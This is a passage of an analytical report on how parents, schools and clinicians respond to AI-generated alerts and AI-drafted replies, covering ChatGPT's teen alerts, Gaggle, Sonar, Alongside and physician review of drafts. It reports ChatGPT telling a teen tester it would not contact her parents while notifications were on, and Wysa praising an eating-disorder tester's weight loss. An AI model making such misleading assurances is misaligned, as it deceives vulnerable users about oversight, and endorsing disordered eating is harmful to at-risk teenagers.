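If no alert arrives, the teenager has only the chatbot's reply. Across 201 prompts that warranted crisis resources, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. About a quarter of the replies after the launch named no hotline, professional or other medical resource. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) also reports OpenAI's response that, in its larger-scale data, the hotline resources displayed to under-18s increased over the same period.

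### What a parent can add

Suppose the alert does arrive, and the fifteen-year-old's mother reads that her daughter recently wrote something that may relate to self-harm. She can't tell whether her daughter wrote it an hour ago or on Tuesday. Her daughter seemed fine at dinner, which would be reassuring if the conversation was on Tuesday but worrying if it was this afternoon. Like a friend who gets an alert, the mother also can't judge ChatGPT's reply, so she won't know to correct any bad advice it gave about treating a wound.

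A parent doesn't always need much information to act. OpenAI advises parents to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgement, help the teenager reach a professional or someone they trust, and call the emergency services if the threat is immediate. A mother can do all of that without a transcript. She can also lock away medicines, cancel her evening plans and notice whether her daughter eats breakfast the next day. If she needs to know more, her daughter can show her the chat. This is probably the best use of the transcript, because the daughter decides whether to share it.

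The strongest clinical support for alerting parents concerns eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that she favours the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents gives parents an active role in restoring the child's weight. But a therapist coaches the parents in that treatment, and an alert gives them a link at most. Fitzsimmons-Craft also noted that less than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever receiving treatment, so many families would get the alert without the coaching.

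It is also hard to decide when to alert parents to a possible eating disorder. Fitzsimmons-Craft cited a meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If OpenAI sent an alert for every sign of disordered eating, more than a fifth of linked families might get one. The company restricts the alerts to behaviour that "could signal a health concern", but when Engadget asked for examples of qualifying conversations, it said only that any conversation indicating possible "serious self-harm" could trigger an alert.

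Alerts can also make families aware of problems that nobody close to the person knows about. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, took her own life in early 2025, and her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Her family, her best friend and her therapist had not known how bad things were, Engadget reported. Trusted Contact did not exist then, and it would have required her to name someone. A person who hides her despair from everyone may not add a contact, which is a good reason to suggest it while she is well.

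### When the parent is the danger

In the test conversations, Amara lives with a father who abuses her, and one of the testers' messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. He was also the obvious person to link to her account, so an email alert could have put her in more danger. The institute does not discuss this problem and counts the missing alert as a failure. A good reviewer who read the whole conversation might have withheld the alert and looked for another way to help. Nothing suggests that this happened, since the other three personas' conversations triggered no alerts either.

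OpenAI describes no step at which its reviewers consider whether the linked parent is safe to tell. It also offers the teenager no second adult, since she can link to only one parent or guardian and can't name a Trusted Contact until she is 18. If she unlinks, the parent gets a notice, and a controlling father may react badly to that as well. Fitzsimmons-Craft accepted that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem, but considered involving families "the best that we have". That is reasonable as a general policy on eating disorders, but it doesn't help Amara. Letting the teenager name an aunt, an older sibling or a school counsellor when the accounts are first linked would take little effort, though an abusive parent might control that choice too.

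Most families are nothing like Amara's, but an alert can still expose something private. Suppose the daughter wrote that she can't go on because she is gay and dreads her parents finding out. The alert would mention self-harm but not her sexuality. Her mother would ask what was wrong, and the girl would have to tell her, lie or refuse to answer while in crisis. Withholding the transcript keeps her parents from reading what she wrote, but it doesn't spare her that conversation. Meta's topic lists may reveal more, depending on how broad the labels are, though the teenager can see what her parents see.

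The institute wants alerts to include the time and more details of the conversation. Including the time would help the parent and reveal almost nothing, but adding details is harder to justify. An alert saying "she asked about methods" would change what a sensible parent does right away, but one saying "she is upset about a girl in her class" could out the child. Reviewers could include facts about the danger and leave out the reasons for the distress, but they would have to make that distinction quickly in every case and would sometimes get it wrong.

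### Would teenagers stop confiding?

Common Sense Media reports that 37% of tweens and teens have used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems, so many could lose an outlet if they stop talking to chatbots. A girl who thinks the chatbot will alert her mother may stop confiding in it, move to another chatbot or register as an adult. She may also be relieved that someone finally knows. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published data on which reaction is most common.

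ChatGPT may be making any loss of trust worse. In September 2026 the chatbot told a tester posing as a linked 16-year-old that it would not contact the parents, although parental notifications were on. This is arguably true, since OpenAI's staff, not the chatbot, decide on alerts, but few 16-year-olds would make that distinction. A teenager whose mother then received an alert would have good reason to feel deceived. Trusted Contact avoids this by warning the user that OpenAI may notify her contact. A teenager warned during a crisis might unlink her account before the alert goes out, so it is probably better to tell her when the accounts are first linked. Meta told both supervising parents and their teenagers about its search alerts before it started sending them.

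### How many families do alerts reach?

OpenAI has not disclosed how many parents and teenagers have linked accounts. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney, the institute's head of AI assessments, and Jenny Radesky, one of its advisers, list that number among the facts they would need to judge the feature, along with how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one when it should. They write that parental controls on social media have done little for most families, who either find them confusing or never set them up.

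Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, made the same point to Engadget and said the companies deliberately make the tools hard to find and use. There is some evidence that the tools are hard to use, but not that this is deliberate. The Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 did not work as described or were difficult to use. In July the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that the parental controls on Facebook and Instagram are too difficult to use, according to Capital Brief.

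Alerts can only go out for users who are linked to a parent or friend. In the earlier worked example with invented accuracy figures, software and reviewers together produced alerts for 72% of real cases, provided that everyone had somebody to alert. If one teenager in five had a linked parent, that would fall to about 14%. The families who link are also unlikely to be typical. Attentive parents are probably more likely to link, and their children may already have an adult to talk to. Some controlling parents will also be keen to link.

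A teenager can also end up outside the teen protections by giving a false age. Over seven days, the institute's testers ran about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about middle school and puberty and stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen version. According to Fried, OpenAI says its system relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. A seven-day test can't rule out a later switch, but a 13-year-old in trouble could go without the protections for those two weeks.

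The biggest gap in the evidence is how parents respond to alerts. OpenAI and Meta have described the advice they send but not what happened afterwards, and there appears to be no independent study. Golin argued that OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a smaller group first, to learn whether they flag the right conversations and lead to better outcomes for teenagers. In such a trial, researchers could ask families a few weeks after an alert whether the parent read it that day, whether the parent and teenager talked, and whether the teenager saw a professional and still confides in anyone. The trial would be difficult to run ethically, because researchers could not withhold alerts about real danger from a comparison group. The companies could still survey the parents they have already alerted, and their teenagers.

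## Who should respond to alerts about students?

Unlike a chatbot company, a school can have an adult outside the family see the student the same day. A counsellor often knows the student already, usually has some training in talking about suicide, and can act even if the danger is at home. But schools close in the afternoon, many have too few counsellors, and alert software raises many false alarms. Sonar, Alongside and Gaggle, three companies that sell to American schools, deal with these limits in very different ways.

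### A coach, a chatbot or a scanner

Students who use Sonar text with a person, whom the company calls a Wellbeing Coach, and never with a chatbot. The AI reminds the coach of earlier conversations, suggests replies and points out possible concerns, but the coach reviews every message before it goes out and is responsible for it. Coaches have at least a bachelor's degree in psychology, social work or a similar field, and 40 to 60 hours of training. They aren't licensed clinicians, but licensed clinicians monitor the conversations live and can step in. *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), an assessment that Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute carried out with psychiatrists at Stanford, describes these arrangements.

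Alongside gives students in grades 4 to 12 a chatbot that teaches them to cope with stress, friendships and low moods. Chats are confidential unless a student reports abuse or harassment, or seems likely to harm herself or someone else. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened in early 2024 when the screening software detected a possible risk. The chatbot asked the student whether it had understood correctly. If she said yes, it asked how serious the danger was, directed her to a crisis line and helped her write a safety plan, while school staff automatically received an email and a text message. If she said no, a clinician at Alongside read the chat within 24 hours.

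That check on denials is valuable because a frightened teenager has many reasons to deny being in danger. Wysa, a consumer app that Common Sense Media also tested, changed the subject when a tester who had mentioned suicide chose the option "You misunderstood". But 24 hours is a long wait if the teenager was in danger when she denied it.

Gaggle's software scans what students write and search for on school devices and in school accounts, at all hours, for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, report that about 1,500 school districts use it to monitor some 6 million students. The software sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious and phone school officials if the danger seems imminent. Bryan and Lurye found role-play sessions with AI chatbots among the files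 that Gaggle flagged in Vancouver, Washington, so a student's chat with an AI on a school laptop could reach her counsellor this way.

Many of Gaggle's competitors leave out the human reviewer. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that only six described a team that checks the software's alerts. It counted Gaggle among those without a team, but Gaggle says it has one, so the true number is probably at least seven.

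| | Sonar | Alongside | Gaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the student writes to | A trained coach | A chatbot | Anyone; the software scans her school account |
| Who first judges the risk | The coach, with clinicians watching | Software, then the student's own answers | Software, then company reviewers |
| Whom the company tells | School staff and the emergency contact | School staff, and guardians in severe cases | School staff |
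| What the student knows | A person reads and answers her | Chats are private unless there is a risk of harm | Often nothing |

### Fifteen minutes to a phone call

Common Sense Media tested Sonar, Alongside and three consumer apps between January and April 2026. Its researchers had over 3,100 exchanges with the apps, using test accounts set to ages 8 to 15, and the Stanford psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. On Sonar, the researchers simulated one crisis involving disordered eating and one involving psychosis. Both times, a staff member phoned the emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The coach told the simulated student about the call and kept talking to her.

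The researchers simulated a crisis from each of three accounts on Alongside. School staff got a notice every time, and a real person followed up with the guardian. In the most serious case, this person also began mandated reporting, which the law requires of certain people who suspect child abuse or neglect. Common Sense Media's summary gives the 15-minute figure for both products, but its account of the simulations mentions a time only for Sonar.

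Two simulations on one product and three on the other are too few to show how reliable either service is. If Sonar made its phone call within 15 minutes only half the time, it would still pass both tests one time in four. Staff may also have responded faster than usual if they knew the accounts belonged to testers. Still, a phone call in every simulation is a much better result than in the institute's later tests of ChatGPT, where the parent accounts mostly received nothing.

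The consumer apps had nobody to make such a call. Wysa, which reports more than 6 million users, responded to signs of an eating disorder by celebrating the tester's weight loss. Earkick and Youper disappeared from the app stores during the assessment. According to Common Sense Media, the AI in the school products also missed warning signs, but a person was there to catch them. In *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026), Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, objects that the testers used a self-help tool for adults and ignored the separate product Wysa sells to schools, but Wysa's terms allow users from the age of 13.

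People also helped with problems less obvious than a crisis. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may repeatedly ask for reassurance, and getting it keeps the disorder going, so a chatbot that provides it at any hour can make her worse. Among the products tested, only Sonar's coaches effectively screened for OCD and directed users to suitable care.

Common Sense Media also found that Alongside had labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None" in its alerts to the school. A counsellor with six alerts will sensibly open the ones marked high first, so a label that is too low can delay her response. The institute recommended that a person approve any lowering of the risk level on alerts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders.

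The testers also found that Alongside did not consistently alert schools to eating disorders. The company told the institute that such disclosures now go to the school without waiting for company staff to review them. Elsa Friis, Alongside's director of product and clinical care, later told Prothero that the company had implemented the assessment's recommendations. Common Sense Media had not confirmed the change to eating-disorder alerts when it published.

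The worry with Sonar is automation bias. Coaches who read suggested replies all evening may come to approve them without much independent judgement. The assessment describes this risk without measuring how often it happens, but the workload makes it plausible. A coach handles about 15 active conversations on average and may have 30 or more within an hour at peak times. If all 30 needed attention, she would have two minutes for each, but Sonar says that only some do at any moment and that it plans its staffing around safety. Common Sense Media suggests training coaches on typical AI errors, rewarding them for catching bad suggestions and reviewing the logs. The logs would show how often each coach changes a suggestion, and a coach who never does probably isn't reading the suggestions closely.

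### How many alerts are about a real problem?

Gaggle says that its reviewers spare schools most of the false alarms. In *Unlocking Student Safety*, a post on the company's blog, McIntosh-Goldman (2025) writes that the reviewers had sent alerts for less than 3% of the content that the AI flagged that school year. This figure doesn't show whether they were right to dismiss the rest.

Records from Lawrence, Kansas, show that Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation. One student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

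The two figures are compatible. If Gaggle's 3% also applied to Lawrence, the software flagged more than 40,000 items there, the company's reviewers passed on about 1,200, and the school considered roughly 400 to be real concerns. The reviewers would have spared the counsellors some 39,000 items, which is very useful. Nobody outside the company can check those items, though. If just one in a thousand came from a student in danger, the reviewers missed 39 students. The positive predictive value of the alerts was also only about one in three, even after human review. False alarms are common for any detector of rare events, but reviewers who can read a whole document should recognise a homework essay.

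In Vancouver, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At one arts school the figure was about one in four. Bryan and Lurye found serious cases among them, as well as false alarms such as an essay about the importance of consent. The 10% figure alone doesn't show that the software flags too many students. K-12 Dive, an education news site, cites a survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which nearly one in three teenage girls said they had seriously considered suicide, so even a perfect detector might flag more than a tenth of a high school. Arts students may also write more about violence and despair because their teachers ask them for stories.

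The number of alerts depends heavily on how a district arranges its monitoring. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, officers told the school board that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, or about one a year for every 800 students. The programme may see only the most serious cases, or the district may have chosen a stricter setting. A parent can't compare Polk's record with Vancouver's without knowing which.

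Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that it searches every student's files without suspicion and so violates the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that Gaggle often intercepts messages about mental health before they reach the teachers, counsellors or parents the students wrote to. If so, the software has sometimes delayed the conversations it is meant to start. The court has not yet ruled on this claim.

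According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, Judge Kathryn Vratil let the constitutional claims against the district go ahead in April 2026. She dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated, and those against the school board and two administrators. The district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it, and Vratil rejected its argument that this ended the case. In July she ordered the district to pay the students about $113,000 in legal costs for breaking the state's open-records law. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a jury trial is due in January 2027.

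The change of supplier may also have removed a layer of review. O'Daffer and colleagues list ManagedMethods among the companies that describe no human reviewers, but they made a mistake about Gaggle, so this needs checking. If they are right, Lawrence's staff now receive whatever the software flags.

### Counsellor, administrator, parent or police

If two in three alerts are false, the harm a false alarm does to the student matters a great deal, and it varies greatly with who receives the alert. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, told Bryan and Lurye that an alert lets her meet a student she may not have met before. Bryn Foster, a sophomore in the same district, was sent to the principal's office after an alert about a mildly violent scene in her short story. Even if both students were well, the one who met the counsellor had a friendly chat, while Foster learned to be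 careful about what she writes for English class.

Administrators can discipline students, so a meeting with one feels like an accusation. In Lawrence, officials called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, but students with copies on their own devices could show that it was a false alarm. Administrators should still respond to some alerts, such as a specific threat against classmates, because few counsellors have the authority to search a locker or evacuate a building.

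Police are a poor choice to respond to alerts about messages that might be jokes. In August 2023, classmates at a Tennessee middle school teased a 13-year-old girl about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered in the school's chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother and the family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, kept her in a cell overnight and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The school district didn't respond to Lurye's request for comment.

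Someone who knew the girl could have read the preceding messages, asked what she meant and talked to her about racism. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under such a rule, the school has little chance to use what it knows before the case goes to police officers, who don't know the child and for whom arrest is an ordinary response. Gaggle's reviewers may also have contributed to the outcome, because somebody at the company presumably read her message and passed it on.

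Lurye also describes the arrest of a Florida teenager over a joke about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's own software detected the joke, and the company alerted the FBI without going through a school. In West Palm Beach, where a school was trying out the monitoring software Lightspeed Alert, a student said two others typed a threat about a teacher and deleted it, and someone took them away about five minutes later. A quick response would be right if the threat was real.

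Police can also respond to an alert about suicide by forcing a student to have a mental health evaluation. In Polk County, the nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under Florida's Baker Act, which lets authorities require an evaluation of someone who poses a risk to herself or others. Some of those evaluations may have saved lives. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic, and a child who does may not confide in anyone next time.

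Parents are the natural recipients of most alerts, and the Vancouver district contacts them immediately about half the time, according to one of its counsellors. A person who can recognise the exceptions should decide whether to tell them, because sometimes a parent is the danger, like the father of the test persona Amara. In the United States, state laws generally make teachers and school counsellors mandated reporters. The duty usually starts with reasonable suspicion, so a counsellor who reads that a father hits his daughter must report it to the child protection authorities or the police, even without proof. Sonar's staff decide in each case whether to contact a parent or make a mandated report.

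Mandated reporting may also lead students to hold back if they know that the adult has to pass on what they say. The files that Bryan and Lurye obtained include a survey whose unknown creator assured students that they weren't writing to a mandated reporter and could tell the whole truth. In response, a Vancouver student described racist bullying and slurs against trans people. Gaggle flagged the answer, and school staff could read it anyway.

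School alerts have also exposed students' sexuality or gender identity. The Vancouver files potentially outed at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family, and in 2023 the board voted to stop using Gaggle. Counsellors are also losing some of their discretion. Common Sense Media notes that some states require school staff to notify parents if a student discloses their sexual or gender identity. In September 2026 the US Justice Department sued the schools of Kansas City, Kansas, for withholding information about students' gender transitions from parents, according to Boston 25 News' *Justice Department sues Kansas school system over policies on transgender students*. The district denies breaking federal law. If the government wins, a counsellor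 who gets an alert about a trans student's despair may find it harder to tell the parents about it without also disclosing the student's gender identity.

All this favours sending alerts about self-harm to a counsellor first, as long as she can contact the parents, the child protection authorities or an ambulance without asking permission. She would need the facts behind the alert as well as a risk label. Alongside tells students that the counsellor will see their answers to the structured questions but not their earlier chat, and asks if they want to add a message. This protects students' privacy and gives the counsellor some information to start with. But because she can't see the chat, she can't judge the chatbot's replies, and a parent who gets an alert has the same problem.

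### When the school is closed

A school that is open seven hours a day for 180 days has staff on site for about 14% of the hours in a year. Sonar reports that 77% of its users write late at night or early in the morning, and its coaches are busiest after school and on weekday evenings. An alert emailed to a counsellor at 2 a.m. on a Saturday may therefore go unanswered until Monday, or until September if it is sent during the summer break.

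O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 companies that monitor students do so around the clock outside school, and ten send after-hours alerts to administrators the school has named. Gaggle and Netsweeper also say they contact the police after hours as needed. For Gaggle, this means requesting a welfare check on the rare occasions when the danger seems imminent and no school official answers the phone. Sonar contacts local authorities if it can't reach any emergency contact. The police may then be the only people available to send, even if they are poorly suited to the job, but a school will need them less often if it names two or three officials to take turns answering the phone.

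Arrangements for responding to alerts at night can also weaken privacy. Reporters gained access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents from Vancouver because the district sent them links that worked without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It keeps the links open until then because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. Three days is longer than this requires, since an alert that nobody has opened by the next morning has already failed to get a quick response.

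Students can also lose access to help at night. Alongside closes the chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours, and refers her to a crisis line or emergency services. The limit discourages dependence on a chatbot, but a lonely 11-year-old who reaches it at midnight may be left with a phone number she is afraid to call. Common Sense Media advises parents to ask their school who receives the alerts and what happens after hours.

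During the day, the main limit is staff time. Vancouver paid Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, which Bryan and Lurye put at about the cost of employing one extra counsellor. One counsellor couldn't watch over more than 20,000 students, so the software finds cases that she never would. But staff also have to spend time on every alert. Lawrence received about 120 a month, of which about 80 were non-issues. If staff spent half an hour on each non-issue, they lost 40 hours a month that they could have spent helping students in trouble. Schools short of counsellors have the strongest reason to buy the software, but they also have the least time to respond to its alerts. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, advised schools to have a mental health response plan and policies on handling alerts before buying a monitoring system.

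Having enough staff to review alerts doesn't help if they fail to act. Gaggle sent nearly 1,000 alerts to the schools of Owasso, Oklahoma, in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 about harassment. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at the high school, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. The finding concerned reports from families rather than software, but officials who dismiss parents' reports are unlikely to respond better to automated alerts.

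### Are students any safer?

Nobody has shown that school monitoring reduces suicide or violence. The most cited study is RAND's 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, which RAND calls a preliminary examination. School staff and health care providers told its researchers about cases in which the software had identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed. The researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to Bryan and Lurye, and no comprehensive research on how the tools affect suicide prevention. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

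The interviews are good evidence that monitoring sometimes finds a student in time, but they can't show how often this happens, or how many students stop writing about their troubles because they know the school is watching. The same Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle was good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know about the flags. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. But a middle-school student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that a member of staff would read what she wrote. A scanner can help students reach an adult, at least if they know about it and trust the person who reads the alerts.

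Alongside has better data, but more on its chatbot than on its alerts. Cohen and colleagues followed students at five schools in Texas and New Mexico who had used the chatbot at least once after the introductory session. Among 43 students, average distress on a 40-point scale fell from 14.3 to 12.4 after one month. Among 85 students with data at three months, it fell from 14.7 to 14.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten of the 85 had improved by a clinically significant amount, and nine had worsened by as much. Hopelessness fell over three months, but depression, anxiety and loneliness showed no significant change across the whole group.

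The study had no control group, so it can't separate the app's effect from whatever else happened that term. The students with the highest distress at the start improved at both later points, but people who answer a questionnaire at their worst moment tend to score better the next time whatever they do. More than 2,800 students had signed in to the app, so those 85 may not be typical. Common Sense Media is generous in calling this the strongest independent evidence on the product's outcomes, since Alongside collected the data itself and Friis is one of the paper's authors.

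Nobody has published a peer-reviewed study of Sonar. The company reports 33% fewer referrals to clinicians and 25% fewer disciplinary incidents at partner schools. Referrals could have fallen because coaches solve problems early or because students who need a clinician stay with a coach. Only follow-up of individual students could show which explanation is right.

School districts could collect much of the missing evidence themselves. RAND recommends that they track what happens to students after an alert. The Associated Press could calculate a false-alarm rate for Lawrence only because the district recorded which alerts its staff judged to be non-issues. Owasso's officials told Bryan and Lurye that they believe the software has saved lives, but that they don't track any measure of how well it works.

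## Do physicians catch errors in AI replies to patients?

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to the messages that patients send through online portals. The clinician reads the draft before the patient does, so she can stop a bad reply, unlike a parent or school counsellor who gets an alert. But she has to notice the mistake first, and in studies physicians often didn't.

### How a draft reaches the clinician

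Clinics began using AI to draft replies because they were receiving too many patient messages. Patients wrote 153% more portal messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, says he sees about 15 patients a day and can have roughly 500 messages a week, which keeps physicians like him working until 9:30 at night.

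*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023. When a message arrived, an OpenAI model classified it as general, results, medications or paperwork. A stronger model, GPT-4, then followed instructions for that category and drafted a reply from the patient's message, the last clinic note and selected data such as age and allergies. The clinician saw the draft inside the patient's electronic record and could start from it or from a blank reply. The system skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

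A model with those materials can't use anything the patient said in a phone call after the last appointment. A clinician may remember the call, but only if she took it.

### Four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how physicians handle faulty AI drafts in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They had 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each edit and "send" 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a typo in a medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

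Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has too little insulin and burns fat instead of sugar, which makes acids build up in the blood. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can look like a stomach virus. A child who doesn't get insulin and fluids in time can die. The draft gave the parent generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

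PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians also missed each of the other errors, and that on average a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. One physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have misjudged those physicians.

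The simulation is too small to give precise rates. If 15 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. Even a 50% miss rate would be alarming when the patient is a child with ketoacidosis. The age of the AI model matters less than in most studies, because the simulation tested whether physicians notice a mistake they are shown.

A bigger limitation is that every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. The patients were also fictional, so a physician who wasn't sure couldn't phone them and had less reason to worry. On the other hand, the physicians presumably knew that researchers would read their replies, and they weren't answering real messages at the end of a long clinic day. It is hard to say whether these differences led physicians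 to miss more errors or fewer than they would in practice.

### Specialists moved toward the draft

A slightly older experiment did include replies that physicians wrote without AI. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist corrected the scenarios to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital first answered the questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each oncologist handled 26 cases.

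The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The drafts were less likely than the oncologists' own replies to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, and more likely to offer general education and advice on self-care. The edited drafts were much more similar to the unedited drafts than to the oncologists' own replies.

In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologists judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. The medical facts in these drafts were usually right, but most of the drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it. The same problem occurred with the planted blood clot and the child's ketoacidosis.

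AI drafts also made the oncologists more consistent. Agreement between two oncologists on the content of a reply rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. This does not show that the replies improved, because two oncologists who accept the same draft will agree whether or not it is right. The researchers suspected that the oncologists were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. Since all the oncologists wrote their own replies first, they may also have put less effort into the second round, when they had the AI drafts.

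### Used one time in five

Clinicians were much more selective in Garcia's live pilot. The 162 participants, who included physicians, nurses and pharmacists, started from the AI draft in 20% of the replies where one was available. The rate was 44% for primary care pharmacists and 15% for primary care physicians and similar practitioners. Replies took about as long as before.

The clinicians still liked the tool. Among the 73 who answered surveys both before and after the pilot, mental workload scores fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion scores also fell. A draft may make a reply easier to start, even if it doesn't save time. But fewer than half the participants answered both surveys, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to do so.

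Low use of AI drafts offers some protection, because a discarded draft can't harm anyone. But it doesn't mean that clinicians discard the right drafts. They may well keep the ones that sound most like their own writing, and a fluent reply about a stomach virus could easily be among them.

### The questions that drafts don't ask

Many drafts go unused because they don't resemble what the clinician wants to write. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured how much drafts differ from clinicians' own replies. They gathered 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at Dartmouth Health from 2020 to 2024, trained models on 144,000 of them, and took test cases from the rest. They compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and had a specially trained model work out what the clinician would have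 to delete and add. No physician edited drafts for patients in this study, because the hospital network doesn't allow the models for live messages.

They measure the match by precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of her own reply that the draft already covers. The best commercial model on their test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on what a good reply contains, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. The clinician would delete four fifths of the draft and still write more than half of her reply herself. Combining the two numbers, they estimate that such drafts would cut her editing by about a quarter.

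It is doubtful that AI drafts save a physician any time, since she has to read each one, check it against the record and decide what to keep. If she reads 240 words a minute and types 40, reading a 169-word draft like those in the Boston experiment takes 42 seconds, and typing a 34-word reply of her own takes 51. The draft then saves time only if she checks and edits it in less than nine seconds. Burdick, who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, guesses in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that drafts bring a substantial benefit only if physicians edit less than 30% of the content. If they have to change 75%, he says, they may spend more time and energy than on a fresh reply.

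The researchers also sorted the sentences in each reply by purpose. The table shows the share of replies that contained each kind of content. The drafts come from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, before and after training meant to add the kinds of content that clinicians value.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models as they were | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
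| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The untrained models rarely asked when the pain started or whether the patient was taking her tablets. They went straight to an explanation and a treatment, which the researchers warn can lead to over-diagnosis and over-treatment. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft attributed it to the medicine and her diet. The physician deleted this and asked if she might be pregnant.

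A physician who reads that draft sees nothing obviously false in it. To notice the missing question, she has to think about the nausea as if there were no draft, which is most of the work of replying. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, someone also needed to ask a question, perhaps about thirst or how often he was urinating, before reassuring his parent.

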